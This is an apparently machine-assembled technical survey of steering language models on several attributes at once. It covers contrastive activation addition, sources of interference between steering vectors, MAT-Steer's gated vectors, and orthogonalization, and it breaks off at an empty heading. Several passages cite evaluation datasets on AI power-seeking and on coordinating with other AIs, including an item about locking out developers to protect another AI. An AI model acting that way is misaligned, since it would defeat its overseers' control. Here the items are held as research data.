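# Methods for steering a language model on several attributes at once without interference

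## Steering vectors and how they interfere

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. The trained weights stay the same, so a developer can switch an edit on for one conversation and off for the next. Researchers have used such edits to make a model more truthful, less flattering or more concise, and to make it answer in another language. An attribute is any property of the output that someone wants to control this way. Steering one attribute at a time works fairly well, but steering several at once often fails because the edits weaken or cancel each other, or because the text stops making sense. Interference is a change in control over one attribute, or in the quality of the text, caused by steering another attribute at the same time.

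### Activations, steering vectors and strength

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the models discussed here have a few dozen layers. For each token, each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs an updated list, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation has thousands of entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and editing the activation moves that point.

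A steering vector is a direction in this space. Adding it to activations makes an attribute stronger, and subtracting it makes the attribute weaker. The usual recipe for finding one is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested on Llama 2 Chat, a family of open models from Meta. They started from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behavior and the other shows its opposite. One question, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. "Yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. They made two copies of every question, identical up to the answer letter at the end, ran both through the model and recorded the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

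$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the answer that shows the behavior, and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for the opposite answer. The two texts in each pair share their topic and wording, so the subtraction cancels those, and averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise.

Steering adds the vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ of every token after the user's prompt: $h' = h + \alpha v$. A negative strength steers in the opposite direction. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength +1 and 0.45 at strength −1. The effect also depends on the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, and in the smaller 7B model the largest effects came at layer 13 and its neighbors.

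Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of steering multipliers because larger ones lowered the quality of free-form answers, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers. Pushing activations so far that the text loses fluency or sense is called over-steering. Most later experiments measure it with a coherence score, typically a grade from 0 to 100 that another language model assigns.

The obvious way to steer K attributes is to extract a vector for each one separately and add them all:

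$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k v_k$$

Plain addition sums the steering vectors for the different attributes. Some researchers average the vectors instead, which changes only the overall scale, so averaging two vectors halves the strength of each. Plain addition needs no training beyond extracting the vectors, and a user can add or drop an attribute at any time.

### Four sources of interference

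Plain addition can fail for four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

- *Overlapping directions*: the vectors for two attributes do not stand at right angles, so a push along one is also a push along the other, or against it.
- *Unequal vector lengths*: one vector is much longer and dominates the sum.
- *Over-steering from the combined push*: vectors that are tolerable alone together move activations too far.
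- *Later-layer and training-data effects*: the layers after the edit are nonlinear and do not respond to two pushes as the sum of two responses, or the examples behind a vector show both attributes at once.

Cosine similarity measures how much two steering vectors overlap. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 for opposite ones. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes rotating activations instead of adding to them, reports cosine similarities for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The similarity was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and +0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

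Suppose all these vectors have length 1 and strength 1. When "concise" and "expert" are added together, the "expert" vector moves the activation by 1 along its own direction, and the "concise" vector moves it by the cosine between the two, −0.45. The total is 0.55. The same holds for "concise", so each attribute receives only 0.55 of the intended push. For "casual" and "empathetic" the total is 1.46, so a strength that suited either tone alone is now nearly 50% too large. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, report a larger cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs, which would give a total of 1.87.

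Differences in vector length make this interference worse. A CAA vector is as long as the average difference it is computed from, and Ghasemi and colleagues found large differences among their personality-trait vectors. At layer 7 the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio dropped to 1.4 by layer 14 and was back up to 1.6 by layer 21. Which trait had the longest vector also changed with depth. If one vector is 2.8 times as long as another and their cosine is −0.45, the net push on the second attribute is 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, so a user who asked for more of that attribute gets less than the unsteered model gives. The first attribute keeps 2.35 of its 2.8. This example is an illustration, since it combines a length ratio from traits at layer 7 with a cosine from tones at layer 14. But for any two vectors with that cosine, the attribute with the shorter vector reverses once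 the length ratio passes about 2.2. At a ratio of 1.4, it keeps 0.37 of its push.

Rescaling every vector to the same length stops one vector from dominating another, but the vectors still overlap, so the right strength for each attribute still depends on all the others. The original CAA work rescaled lengths across the whole set of behaviors under study. Ogasawara and colleagues object that including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in that set then changes how strongly one steers toward wealth-seeking. Picking a better layer does not solve the problem either, because the choice of layer changes which attributes interfere. In measurements by Ghasemi and colleagues, the same pair of tones could be near-orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

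Over-steering results from the total distance the vectors move an activation. Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 move it by 1.41, four move it by 2, and two with a cosine similarity of 0.46 move it by 1.71. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes activations leaving their natural distribution, with each further vector compounding the damage. The decline can be abrupt. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B by CAA, coherence fell from 90.1 at half the reference strength to 45.8 at full strength and 6.0 at double. The trait scores stayed near 2 out of 10 throughout, so in that model the text became incoherent before the traits appeared.

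This arithmetic assumes that the push along a vector equals the amount of the attribute in the output, which is roughly true for small edits. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect on the output as proportional to strength near a reference point. Further away, the attention, feed-forward and normalization steps of the later layers make the relation nonlinear. Even orthogonal vectors can interfere, because normalization rescales the whole activation to a standard size. If an activation of length 10 receives an orthogonal push of length 10, its length becomes 14.1, and rescaling reduces every original component to about 71% of what it would have been without the push, including any part that expressed a second attribute.

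The training examples are the other half of this fourth source. In image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) considers pairs that contrast "a young woman" with "an old man". The resulting vector changes gender along with age. Something similar can happen with text. One item in the coordination dataset that Ogasawara and colleagues used asks whether the model would lock out developers to protect another AI that they want to limit because it is too powerful. A "yes" shows both coordination and a desire for power, and items like that plausibly account for some of the 0.87.

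Some overlap between steering vectors comes from faulty examples, and better examples can fix it. Other overlap may be part of how the model represents the world. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *PERSONA* that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point partly the same way, and suggest that this is because ordinary text often describes anxious people as inattentive. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also reports correlated vectors for agreeableness and openness. Removing the overlap between such vectors might also remove part of the attribute itself.

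### How much plain addition loses

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran the first systematic test of combined steering vectors in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They extracted CAA vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat for five behaviors: wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy, and myopia, which here means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. They summed or averaged the five vectors, with or without the strengths that had worked best individually, and then added or subtracted the result, which gave eight versions. They called the results "largely unsuccessful". Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking lost its effect in all eight versions, and the immigration effect tended to reverse, so that adding the vector lowered the score. The sycophancy vector had almost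 no effect even alone. In some versions the model gave almost the same answer to every question.

They also tried putting each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15. The vectors could still interfere, because the vector at layer 12 is added to activations that the edit at layer 11 has already changed. Steering for myopia and wealth-seeking worked about as well as it did alone, but the effects on the other two behaviors that steering had worked on were weaker and less stable. Accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of ±1.

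A small experiment by Ogasawara and colleagues shows how steering vectors can interfere. They wanted Llama 2 7B Chat to be warm but not sycophantic, as one would want of a model that talks to patients. Unsteered, it scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Applying the sycophancy vector at strength −1 lowered sycophancy to 46.0, but it also lowered warmth by 35 points, to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector at +1 brought sycophancy to 51.5 and warmth to 30.0, still far below the unsteered warmth score. The warmth vector raised warmth by 3.5 points in combination, close to the 4.5 points it added alone, but this was too little to offset the side effect of the sycophancy vector.

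In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (July 2026) ran a broader test on writing preferences such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or emojis. They first tuned each vector alone, choosing the layer and strength that produced the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Then they steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two traits at once, combining the vectors in four ways, one of which they tried at two layers.

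| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: points lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second made orthogonal to first, then summed | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

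Points lost are the drop in trait expression, on a scale of 0 to 100, from what each vector achieved alone. Subbiah and colleagues report a reduction of at least 15%, but these are points. The vectors scored about 72 to 77 alone, so the relative loss is roughly 22% to 52%. The coherence columns show over-steering almost by itself. Strengths chosen to keep the text coherent with one vector produced incoherent text with two. Rescaling to unit length avoided that but reduced trait expression.

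With four traits, most of the methods showed no expression at all or scored below zero, meaning the output was contrary to the preference. This is partly because averaging more vectors dilutes each one. For the unit-length method, Subbiah and colleagues fixed the strength at twice the average vector length, which exactly offsets the halving from averaging two vectors. With four vectors, the same setting leaves each at half the strength it had in a pair. They note that the strength probably needs to rise with the number of traits, and a more exhaustive search over strengths might recover part of the loss. They also tested only two fairly small models.

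Averages like these hide how much depends on the particular pair. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, both vectors at layer 20 and both at strength 2.5, the top of their range. They sorted the outcomes under three labels, comparing each trait's score in the pair with its best score alone:

- *constructive*, if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points;
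- *dominant*, if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20;
- *destructive*, if both lose more than 20.

They counted 64 constructive pairs, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. As written, the rules let a pair count as both dominant and destructive, for example when one trait drops from 90 to 60 and the other collapses.

Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 on it and steering adds little, and steerable if it starts lower and steering raises it. All 40 destructive pairs joined two steerable traits. This makes sense, since a natural trait appears without its vector, but it also means that pairs with a natural trait hardly test how vectors combine. Only 35 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits (29%) were constructive. Zeng and colleagues ran no control with random vectors of the same length, so some of the destructive results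 may be over-steering that any two large vectors would have caused.

Some studies report that plain addition works, and the same distinction explains one of these results. Feng and colleagues added the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate", and the model scored high on both extraversion and agreeableness in a personality questionnaire. They conclude that overlap between vectors does not stop addition from working. But the unsteered model already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion, so steering could add little to that trait for interference to remove.

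*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample. Kang and colleagues combined a change of output language with a second behavior in four models of up to 70 billion parameters, adding each vector at the layer and strength that suited it. When the second behavior was related to refusals, its vector was almost exactly orthogonal to the language vectors, and addition beat written instructions in all four models. When it was conciseness, whose vector overlapped slightly with the language vectors at later layers, addition mostly did worse than written instructions. Kang and colleagues conjecture that near-orthogonality allows vectors to be added. Their results fit that, but they tested no pair that overlaps as much as "concise" and "expert". They also always added the language vector at an earlier layer than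 the other, so separation by layer could partly explain the results.

A claim to have removed interference can therefore be measured in three ways. The most direct is to check that each attribute keeps the strength it had under single-vector steering, because a method can beat the unsteered model on every attribute and still lose half the strength of each. A stricter test is independence, meaning that changing the setting of one attribute leaves the others where they were. The sycophancy vector failed this test because it changed warmth. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which uses a different family of language models, measures something close to independence as the average shift, relative to the unsteered model, in attributes that were not being steered. A method that does nothing would score perfectly on this measure. The third measure, coherence, has the same weakness. The unit-length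 vectors at layer 16 of Qwen scored 97.0 on coherence but had the largest loss of expression in the table. The text therefore has to stay coherent at strengths where the attributes show, and a good result on any one of the three measures means little without the other two.

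## MAT-Steer: learned vectors with gates and penalties

Plain addition adds the same steering vectors at the same strength to every token, whether or not the token needs them, and uses separately extracted vectors without modification. Multi-Attribute Targeted Steering (MAT-Steer), described in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), instead trains all the vectors together and gives each one a gate, a small learned function that sets how much of the vector each token receives. Penalties during training keep the gate values low and push the vectors toward right angles with one another.

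Nguyen and colleagues call activation steering inference-time intervention (ITI), and argue that earlier ITI methods fail to scale when attributes conflict, as when a developer wants answers that are more helpful and also less toxic. Their design addresses most of the causes of interference that arise when steering vectors are simply added together. The right-angle penalty addresses overlapping directions, and the gates and a final rescaling step address over-steering. Training the vectors together lets their lengths adjust to one another. The design does not directly address interference from the layers after the edit, or from training examples that show two attributes at once.

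### The edit, worked out for one token

For an activation $a$ and $T$ attributes, MAT-Steer computes

$$f(a) = a + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t(a)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(a) = \sigma(w_t a + b_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the steering vector for attribute $t$. The gate $G_t$ takes the dot product of the activation and a learned list of weights $w_t$, adds a learned number $b_t$, and passes the result through the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate is in effect a simple classifier that estimates whether the token needs correcting. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so each attribute adds 8,193 learned numbers to a model with eight billion weights. Of these, 4,096 are in $\theta_t$, 4,096 are in $w_t$, and one is $b_t$.

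Suppose activations had only three entries, and take $a = (2, 1, 2)$, which has length 3. Let one attribute be non-toxicity and the other truthfulness, with these made-up parameters:

| | Non-toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weights $w$ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, −1) |
| Gate offset $b$ | −1 | 1 |
| $w a + b$ | 1 | −2 |
| Gate $G(a)$ | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Steering vector $\theta$ | (−2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
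| Gate times vector | (−1.46, 0.73, 0) | (0, 0.12, 0.24) |

Adding the last row to $a$ gives (0.54, 1.85, 2.24). The gates classify this token as somewhat toxic and mostly truthful, so it gets 73% of the toxicity vector and 12% of the truthfulness vector.

MAT-Steer then rescales the edited activation to the length it had before:

$$\tilde{a} = f(a)\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert f(a) \rVert}$$

The edited activation has length 2.95, so the rescaling multiplies it by 1.016, giving (0.55, 1.88, 2.27). The correction is small here because the gates kept the edit small. Plain addition at strength 1 would have given (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, two thirds longer than the original activation.

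The two vectors in this example have a cosine similarity of 0.2, so the non-toxicity vector also pushes the activation along the truthfulness direction, by 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.15 of a vector length. The truthfulness gate is nearly shut, so the truthfulness vector contributes only 0.12. More than half of the push toward truthfulness therefore comes from the non-toxicity vector. A gate scales only its own vector and can't reduce what other vectors add in the same direction, so the method needs a separate penalty on overlap.

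All the gates read the same unedited activation, so the order of the attributes makes no difference. The order did matter when van der Weij and colleagues put each vector at its own layer. The gate also replaces the strength $\alpha$, so a user can't adjust each attribute separately unless someone adds a multiplier in front of the gate. Training determines how truthful or non-toxic the output should be, for all the attributes together.

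### Matching distributions instead of means

Training needs good and bad examples of every attribute. Let $A_t^{+}$ be the activations from good examples of attribute $t$ and $A_t^{-}$ those from bad ones. CAA would take the difference between their means. MAT-Steer is stricter and aims to give the edited bad activations the same distribution as the good ones. It measures the remaining gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues introduced for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

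The MMD starts from a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which gives 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD between two distributions $P$ and $Q$, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) states it, is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]$$

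where $X$ and $X'$ are drawn from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. In words, it is the average similarity within the first group plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If the groups are alike, points are as similar across them as within them, and the total is zero. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition: take every function of limited size in a family that the kernel defines, and find the one whose average differs most between the two groups. That largest difference is the MMD. With a Gaussian kernel it reaches zero only when the distributions are the same, whereas two quite different distributions can share a mean.

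A one-dimensional toy example shows the benefit of this. Suppose both good activations are 1 and the two bad ones are −1 and 1, so one "bad" activation is already fine. This is common in practice because a false or toxic answer contains many harmless words. The good mean is 1 and the bad mean is 0, so the CAA vector is +1. The table uses the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, includes each point's similarity to itself, and omits the rescaling step.

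| Edit | Bad activations end up at | Squared MMD from the good ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 and 1 | 0.43 |
| Add the CAA vector to both | 0 and 2 | 0.35 |
| Vector of 2, gate $\sigma(-4a)$ | 0.96 and 1.04 | about 0 |

Plain addition makes the two means equal, but it moves the bad point only halfway to its target and pushes the fine one past its target. The gated edit moves the bad point, at −1, by almost 2 and the fine point by only 0.04. A fixed shift can't do this because it moves every point by the same amount, which leaves the shape of the group unchanged. The MMD penalizes the wrong shape, and the gate lets the edit change it.

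The result depends on the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. If the bandwidth is far too small, a bad activation has almost no similarity to any good one, and moving it slightly barely changes that, so training gets almost no signal. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* describes the usual rule of thumb of setting the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of points.

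The full objective adds up the squared MMD over the attributes and then adds the penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{MMD}^2\!\left(A_t^{+}, f(A_t^{-})\right) + \lambda_{\text{pos}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{\text{ortho}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}}$$

For question answering, Nguyen and colleagues set the weights to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in that order. Since $f$ contains every attribute's vector, the truthfulness vector also affects the objective's measure of how well the edit repairs toxic activations. Vectors trained this way can adapt to one another, unlike separately extracted vectors. However, Ghasemi and colleagues object that methods of this kind need new labeled data and new training whenever someone adds or swaps an attribute.

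### The penalties on the gates

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ adds a penalty when a gate opens on an activation that is already good. The MMD term compares edited bad activations with unedited good ones, so it doesn't measure what the edit would do to a good activation. At run time the tokens are unlabeled, and all of them go through the gates. Without the penalty, a gate could stay wide open everywhere, satisfy the MMD term on the bad examples and damage every token that was already fine.

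The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ sums the absolute values of the gates, $\sum |G_t(a)|$, including those for activations that do need steering. For these activations, the MMD term favors a wide-open gate, but the sparsity term increases as the gate opens, so a gate should open only where the improvement in the MMD term outweighs the added penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero when applied to a linear model.

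The sparsity penalty cannot make a gate exactly zero, because a sigmoid never outputs zero. The penalty also weakens as the gate closes. Its gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is proportional to $G(1-G)$, which is 0.25 for a half-open gate, 0.09 for a gate at 0.1 and about 0.01 for a gate at 0.01. An L1 penalty on an ordinary coefficient has a gradient of constant size until the coefficient reaches zero. So "sparse" in MAT-Steer means that most gates are small, and every vector still affects every token slightly.

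On toxic text, Nguyen and colleagues found that the toxicity gate was at 0.61, while the gates for the other attributes averaged 0.14. Plain addition at strength 1 is equivalent to setting every gate to 1, so if the vectors are equally long, gating reduces the off-target push from 100% of the intended push to 23%. That is a large reduction, and the gates clearly respond to the right kind of text. But the 0.14 average could describe a gate that is slightly open on every token or one that is shut on most tokens and wide open on a few, and these would affect the text quite differently.

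These small off-target pushes matter more as the number of attributes grows, and Nguyen and colleagues took the method from one attribute up to five. Suppose the gate values on toxic text held for five orthogonal vectors of equal length, with one gate at 0.61 and four at 0.14. The four off-target pushes would combine to 0.28 of a vector length, and the whole edit would measure 0.67, against 0.61 for the toxicity vector alone. Plain addition of the same five vectors would move the activation by 2.24 vector lengths. On this arithmetic, over-steering should grow very slowly with the number of attributes, as long as most texts need only one or two corrections. A text that is toxic, false and biased at once would open several gates, and the edit would grow much as it does in plain addition.

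Gate values are also an imperfect measure of how much steering takes place, because the push on a token is the gate times the vector, and none of the penalties depends on the vector's length. A gate of 0.10 on a vector of length 20 moves the activation as far as a gate of 0.20 on a vector of length 10, with half the sparsity penalty. Training could therefore lower the penalty partly by shrinking the gates and lengthening the vectors, without reducing the edit. Unless the vectors are about equally long, comparing 0.61 with 0.14 shows how selective the gates are but little about how far each attribute moved the activation.

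### The penalty on overlap

The last term adds up the squared cosine similarity of every pair of steering vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_{t \neq t'} \left(\frac{\theta_t \cdot \theta_{t'}}{\lVert \theta_t \rVert\,\lVert \theta_{t'} \rVert}\right)^2$$

Because the cosine is squared, the penalty is the same for cosines of 0.45 and −0.45, although the first pair of vectors would reinforce each other and the second would partly cancel. Squaring also makes the penalty act mainly on pairs that overlap heavily. The two vectors in the worked example have a cosine of 0.2 and a squared cosine of 0.04, so the penalty is only 0.004 after applying the weight of 0.1. The leak from one vector into the other is proportional to the unsquared cosine, so it is 20% of the push. For the power-seeking and coordination vectors, which have a cosine of 0.87, the squared cosine is 0.76, nineteen times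 as large, while the leak is only about four times as large.

The penalty is deliberately soft because fully separating related attributes, such as correctness and helpfulness, could remove part of what they mean. Training can keep an overlap between vectors if it reduces the MMD by more than it adds to the penalty, whereas methods that orthogonalize vectors after extraction set their cosine to exactly zero. The drawback is that a user who wants a correct but unhelpfully terse answer cannot count on steering the two attributes separately.

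Even a cosine of exactly zero would only guarantee independence at the layer of the edit, and geometry at that layer doesn't always predict the effect on the output. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted both effects. The paper also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the direction for refusing requests and its measured effect on refusals. It concludes that a forecast has to follow the edit through the later layers.

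Orthogonality still helps when vectors overlap heavily. *GEMS* (2026), a method for injecting several meanings into a model at once, used three vectors whose pairwise cosines ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. Orthogonalizing them before injection disturbed the steered layers less and kept the output more faithful to its context than injecting them unchanged. When vectors start out nearly orthogonal, MAT-Steer's orthogonality penalty has little to change, and any interference they cause has a source that the penalty doesn't address.

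The rescaling step is one such source, because it shrinks the original activation just as the model's own normalization does. With an orthogonal edit half as long as the activation, rescaling shrinks every original component by 11%. The gates keep most edits short, so the loss should usually be smaller. But rescaling also keeps the activation at its usual length, which limits how far it can move when several gates open together.

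### Results on question answering and HelpSteer

Nguyen and colleagues steered truthfulness, toxicity and bias together and tested each on its own benchmark. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a popular falsehood. Toxigen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. The strongest ITI rival was LITO, which generates answers at several steering strengths and learns to choose among them. These are the accuracies, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B:

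| | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

MAT-Steer improved all three attributes, by 12.0, 9.5 and 8.6 points over the unsteered model, and beat LITO by an average of 3.0 points. By this measure it also outperformed parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights instead of editing activations.

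The table has no scores for each vector used alone, so it doesn't show how much interference remains. Accuracy on fixed answers is also a weak measure of over-steering, since a model can choose the right option and still write badly. The baseline scores are uncertain too. Ogasawara and colleagues measured 63.0, 89.0 and 59.5 for the unsteered instruction-tuned version of the model, though they could not fully reproduce the data split. Ghasemi and colleagues found that MAT-Steer barely changed a set of personality traits.

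HelpSteer is a better test of writing quality. It contains 37,120 prompts with responses. People rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nguyen and colleagues used it to improve several of these qualities at once, and MAT-Steer won 55.82% of its head-to-head comparisons with the best ITI baseline, a modest advantage. This supports the claim that MAT-Steer does not gain control by making text less coherent, at least relative to the other ITI methods. It is weaker evidence about interference, because a single win rate can rise when one quality improves a lot and another gets worse.

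### What the ablation measures

Nguyen and colleagues ran an ablation on the penalties, removing one at a time to see what each contributes, and reported the effect on TruthfulQA. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the ablation started from the Llama score of 61.94.

| Penalty removed | Points lost on TruthfulQA | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between vectors | 2.25 | 59.69 |
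| Sparsity of the gates | 3.86 | 58.08 |
| Opening on good activations | 4.57 | 57.37 |

The paper's text attributes the loss of 3.86 to removing the penalty on good activations, but its table attributes it to removing the sparsity penalty. Either way, both gate penalties matter more than the overlap penalty. Removing either gate penalty would put MAT-Steer below LITO's 58.63, but removing the overlap penalty would not.

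These numbers measure accuracy on one attribute, so they don't rank the parts by how much interference each removes. The gate penalties would be useful even if truthfulness were the only attribute being steered. A gate that opens on true statements and pushes them somewhere else lowers the TruthfulQA score even without a second attribute. This over-correction probably accounts for much of the 3.86 and the 4.57.

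The overlap penalty is different because it applies to pairs of vectors, so it vanishes when there is only one attribute. Any contribution it makes must therefore depend on the other vectors. Removing it caused the smallest loss in the table, 2.25 points, but this is the only loss that must involve interference. It covers only the effect of the toxicity and bias vectors on truthfulness. Removing the penalty might have lowered the Toxigen score by ten points or left it unchanged. It might even have raised the score, if toxic and biased text share a direction that the penalty was splitting.

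The 2.25-point difference is also small relative to the likely noise. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the difference is at most about 18 answers, and a score near 62% on the full set has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. Both versions answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but different training runs would add variation. The choice of attributes is another reason not to dismiss orthogonality on this evidence. If the vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias hardly overlapped to begin with, the penalty had little to correct. A pair like warmth and sycophancy would be a harder test.

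An ablation that tests for interference would remove each component in turn and report scores on all three benchmarks. It would also include a version that steers one attribute at a time. The gap between the one-attribute and three-attribute scores would measure the interference, and the ablation would show how much of that gap each penalty closes.

### The token-selection table

The gates, which select the tokens to edit, are the most distinctive part of MAT-Steer. The paper tests them in one table by comparing MAT-Steer with the unsteered model and with a variant that edits all tokens.

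The rows appear to come from different models. The scores for the unsteered model match the paper's scores elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, while the MAT-Steer scores match those for Llama-3.1-8B. The row for editing all tokens matches Qwen's scores under the original ITI method on two of the three benchmarks. This is most likely a copying mistake made while assembling the table, since the same numbers are consistent with their labels in the main results.

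Whatever the cause, the difference between the top and bottom rows mixes the benefit of steering with the difference in starting scores between two models, so the table cannot show how much choosing tokens improves on editing all of them. If the all-tokens row really is ITI, it differs from MAT-Steer in how the vectors were learned as well as where they were applied, so even a table drawn from a single model would not isolate the effect of the gates. Isolating it would require keeping the trained vectors, setting every gate to the same tuned constant, and comparing this version with the original on the same model.

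## Orthogonalizing vectors after they are extracted

MAT-Steer discourages overlap between its steering vectors while it trains them. It takes less compute to extract each vector separately and then remove the overlap with a few lines of linear algebra, which makes the cosine between the vectors exactly zero. This addresses only the interference caused by overlapping directions, and it can weaken the vectors.

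### Three ways to remove an overlap

Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization takes the vectors in a fixed order. It keeps the first one, subtracts from the second its projection on the first, subtracts from the third its projections on both of the new vectors, and so on. It then rescales each result to length 1. For unit vectors $u_p$ and $u_c$, with $u_p$ first, this gives

$$e_p = u_p, \qquad e_c = \frac{u_c - (u_c\cdot u_p)\,u_p}{\lVert u_c - (u_c\cdot u_p)\,u_p\rVert}$$

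Ogasawara and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for power-seeking and for coordination with other AIs. Orthogonalizing the coordination vector against the power vector leaves the power vector unchanged but reduces the coordination vector to a remainder of length $\sqrt{1-0.87^2} = 0.49$. After rescaling, this remainder has a cosine of only 0.49 with the original coordination vector. To move an activation one unit along the original coordination direction, a user must then add about two units of the new vector, which makes over-steering more likely. Reversing the order preserves the coordination vector and distorts the power vector by the same amount, so an arbitrary choice determines which attribute is affected.

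Symmetric orthogonalization, which Per-Olov Löwdin devised for quantum chemistry, treats all vectors alike. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (Torun, 2025) describes its output as the orthogonal set with the smallest total squared distance from the original vectors. If the columns of $U$ are the original unit vectors and $O = U^\top U$ is the table of their cosines, the new vectors are the columns of $U O^{-1/2}$. With two vectors, each turns away from the other by the same angle until they are 90° apart. If their original cosine is 0.87, they start 29.5° apart, so each turns by 30.2° and keeps a cosine of 0.86 with its original.

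A third option is to subtract from each original vector its projection on the other original vector. The resulting vectors are not orthogonal to each other. For two vectors, *Coherence, superposition, and Löwdin symmetric orthogonalization* (2022) gives their cosine as the negative of the original cosine, so here it is −0.87.

| | Power: cosine with its original | Coordination: cosine with its original | New power vs. original coordination | New coordination vs. original power |
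|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gram-Schmidt, power first | 1 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Symmetric | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each minus its projection on the other | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The table is an illustration, since Ogasawara and colleagues used a different method for this pair. The last two columns matter most for interference. If the model reads an attribute by projecting an activation onto the attribute's original direction, Gram-Schmidt protects power from the coordination vector but doesn't protect coordination from the power vector. Symmetric orthogonalization still leaves each vector with half a push on the other attribute, even though the two new vectors are orthogonal. Only mutual subtraction removes both side effects at the layer of the edit, and it leaves each vector with about half its original direction.

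### Orthogonal personality vectors

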